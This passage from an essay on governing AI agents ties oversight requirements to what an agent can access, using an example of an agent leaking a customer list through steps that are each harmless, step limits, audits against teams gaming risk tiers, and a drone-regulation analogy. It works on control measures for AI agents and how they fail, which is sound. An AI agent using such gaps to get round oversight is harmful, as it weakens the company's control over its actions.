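| Customers' data, payments or messages to outsiders | The same person, with outside testers | All of the above, a trial beside attentive reviewers, and new tests for each model |
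| Systems whose failure could kill people | A public body that can refuse | Proof that limits outside the agent prevent the harm |

The first column lists what the agent can access rather than what its user asks for, because an agent asked to tidy a calendar may have the payroll password. Backups also have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice a mistake. If the company keeps them for 30 days but checks its records every quarter, most errors in the second row will be irreversible by the time anyone finds them.

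Scaling works worst where individually harmless actions combine to cause harm. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and later make the folder public so that a contractor can open it. The company can reverse either action, but it cannot get the list back once a stranger has downloaded it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without a person involved. The limit is easy to check, but the paper assumes that each action is harmless on its own, and a single command can overwrite a shared file. A company would also need to limit what each action can affect.

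Somebody also has to assign each agent to a row, and the team that wants the agent will prefer a low one. The EU's test of a significant change has the same weakness. Random audits of agents in the lowest row would help, because a team could not count on a wrong assignment going unnoticed.

Fixed categories can also take away permissions that operators have already earned. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that drone experts saw a substantial gap between what the FAA already approves case by case and what its proposed rule would allow. A company that adopts a table like this one would need a way to make exceptions, and each exception would bring back some of the delay.

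The approach breaks down in the last row of the table. The FAA can require certified equipment for its riskiest flights because engineers know how to certify some equipment. For the most capable agents, the evidence that a regulator should demand may not exist. Falling back on a supervisor provides little control if that person approves nearly everything. A company in that position would do better to restrict what the agent can access until it belongs in a higher row, even if the agent then does less of the work the company wanted it for.
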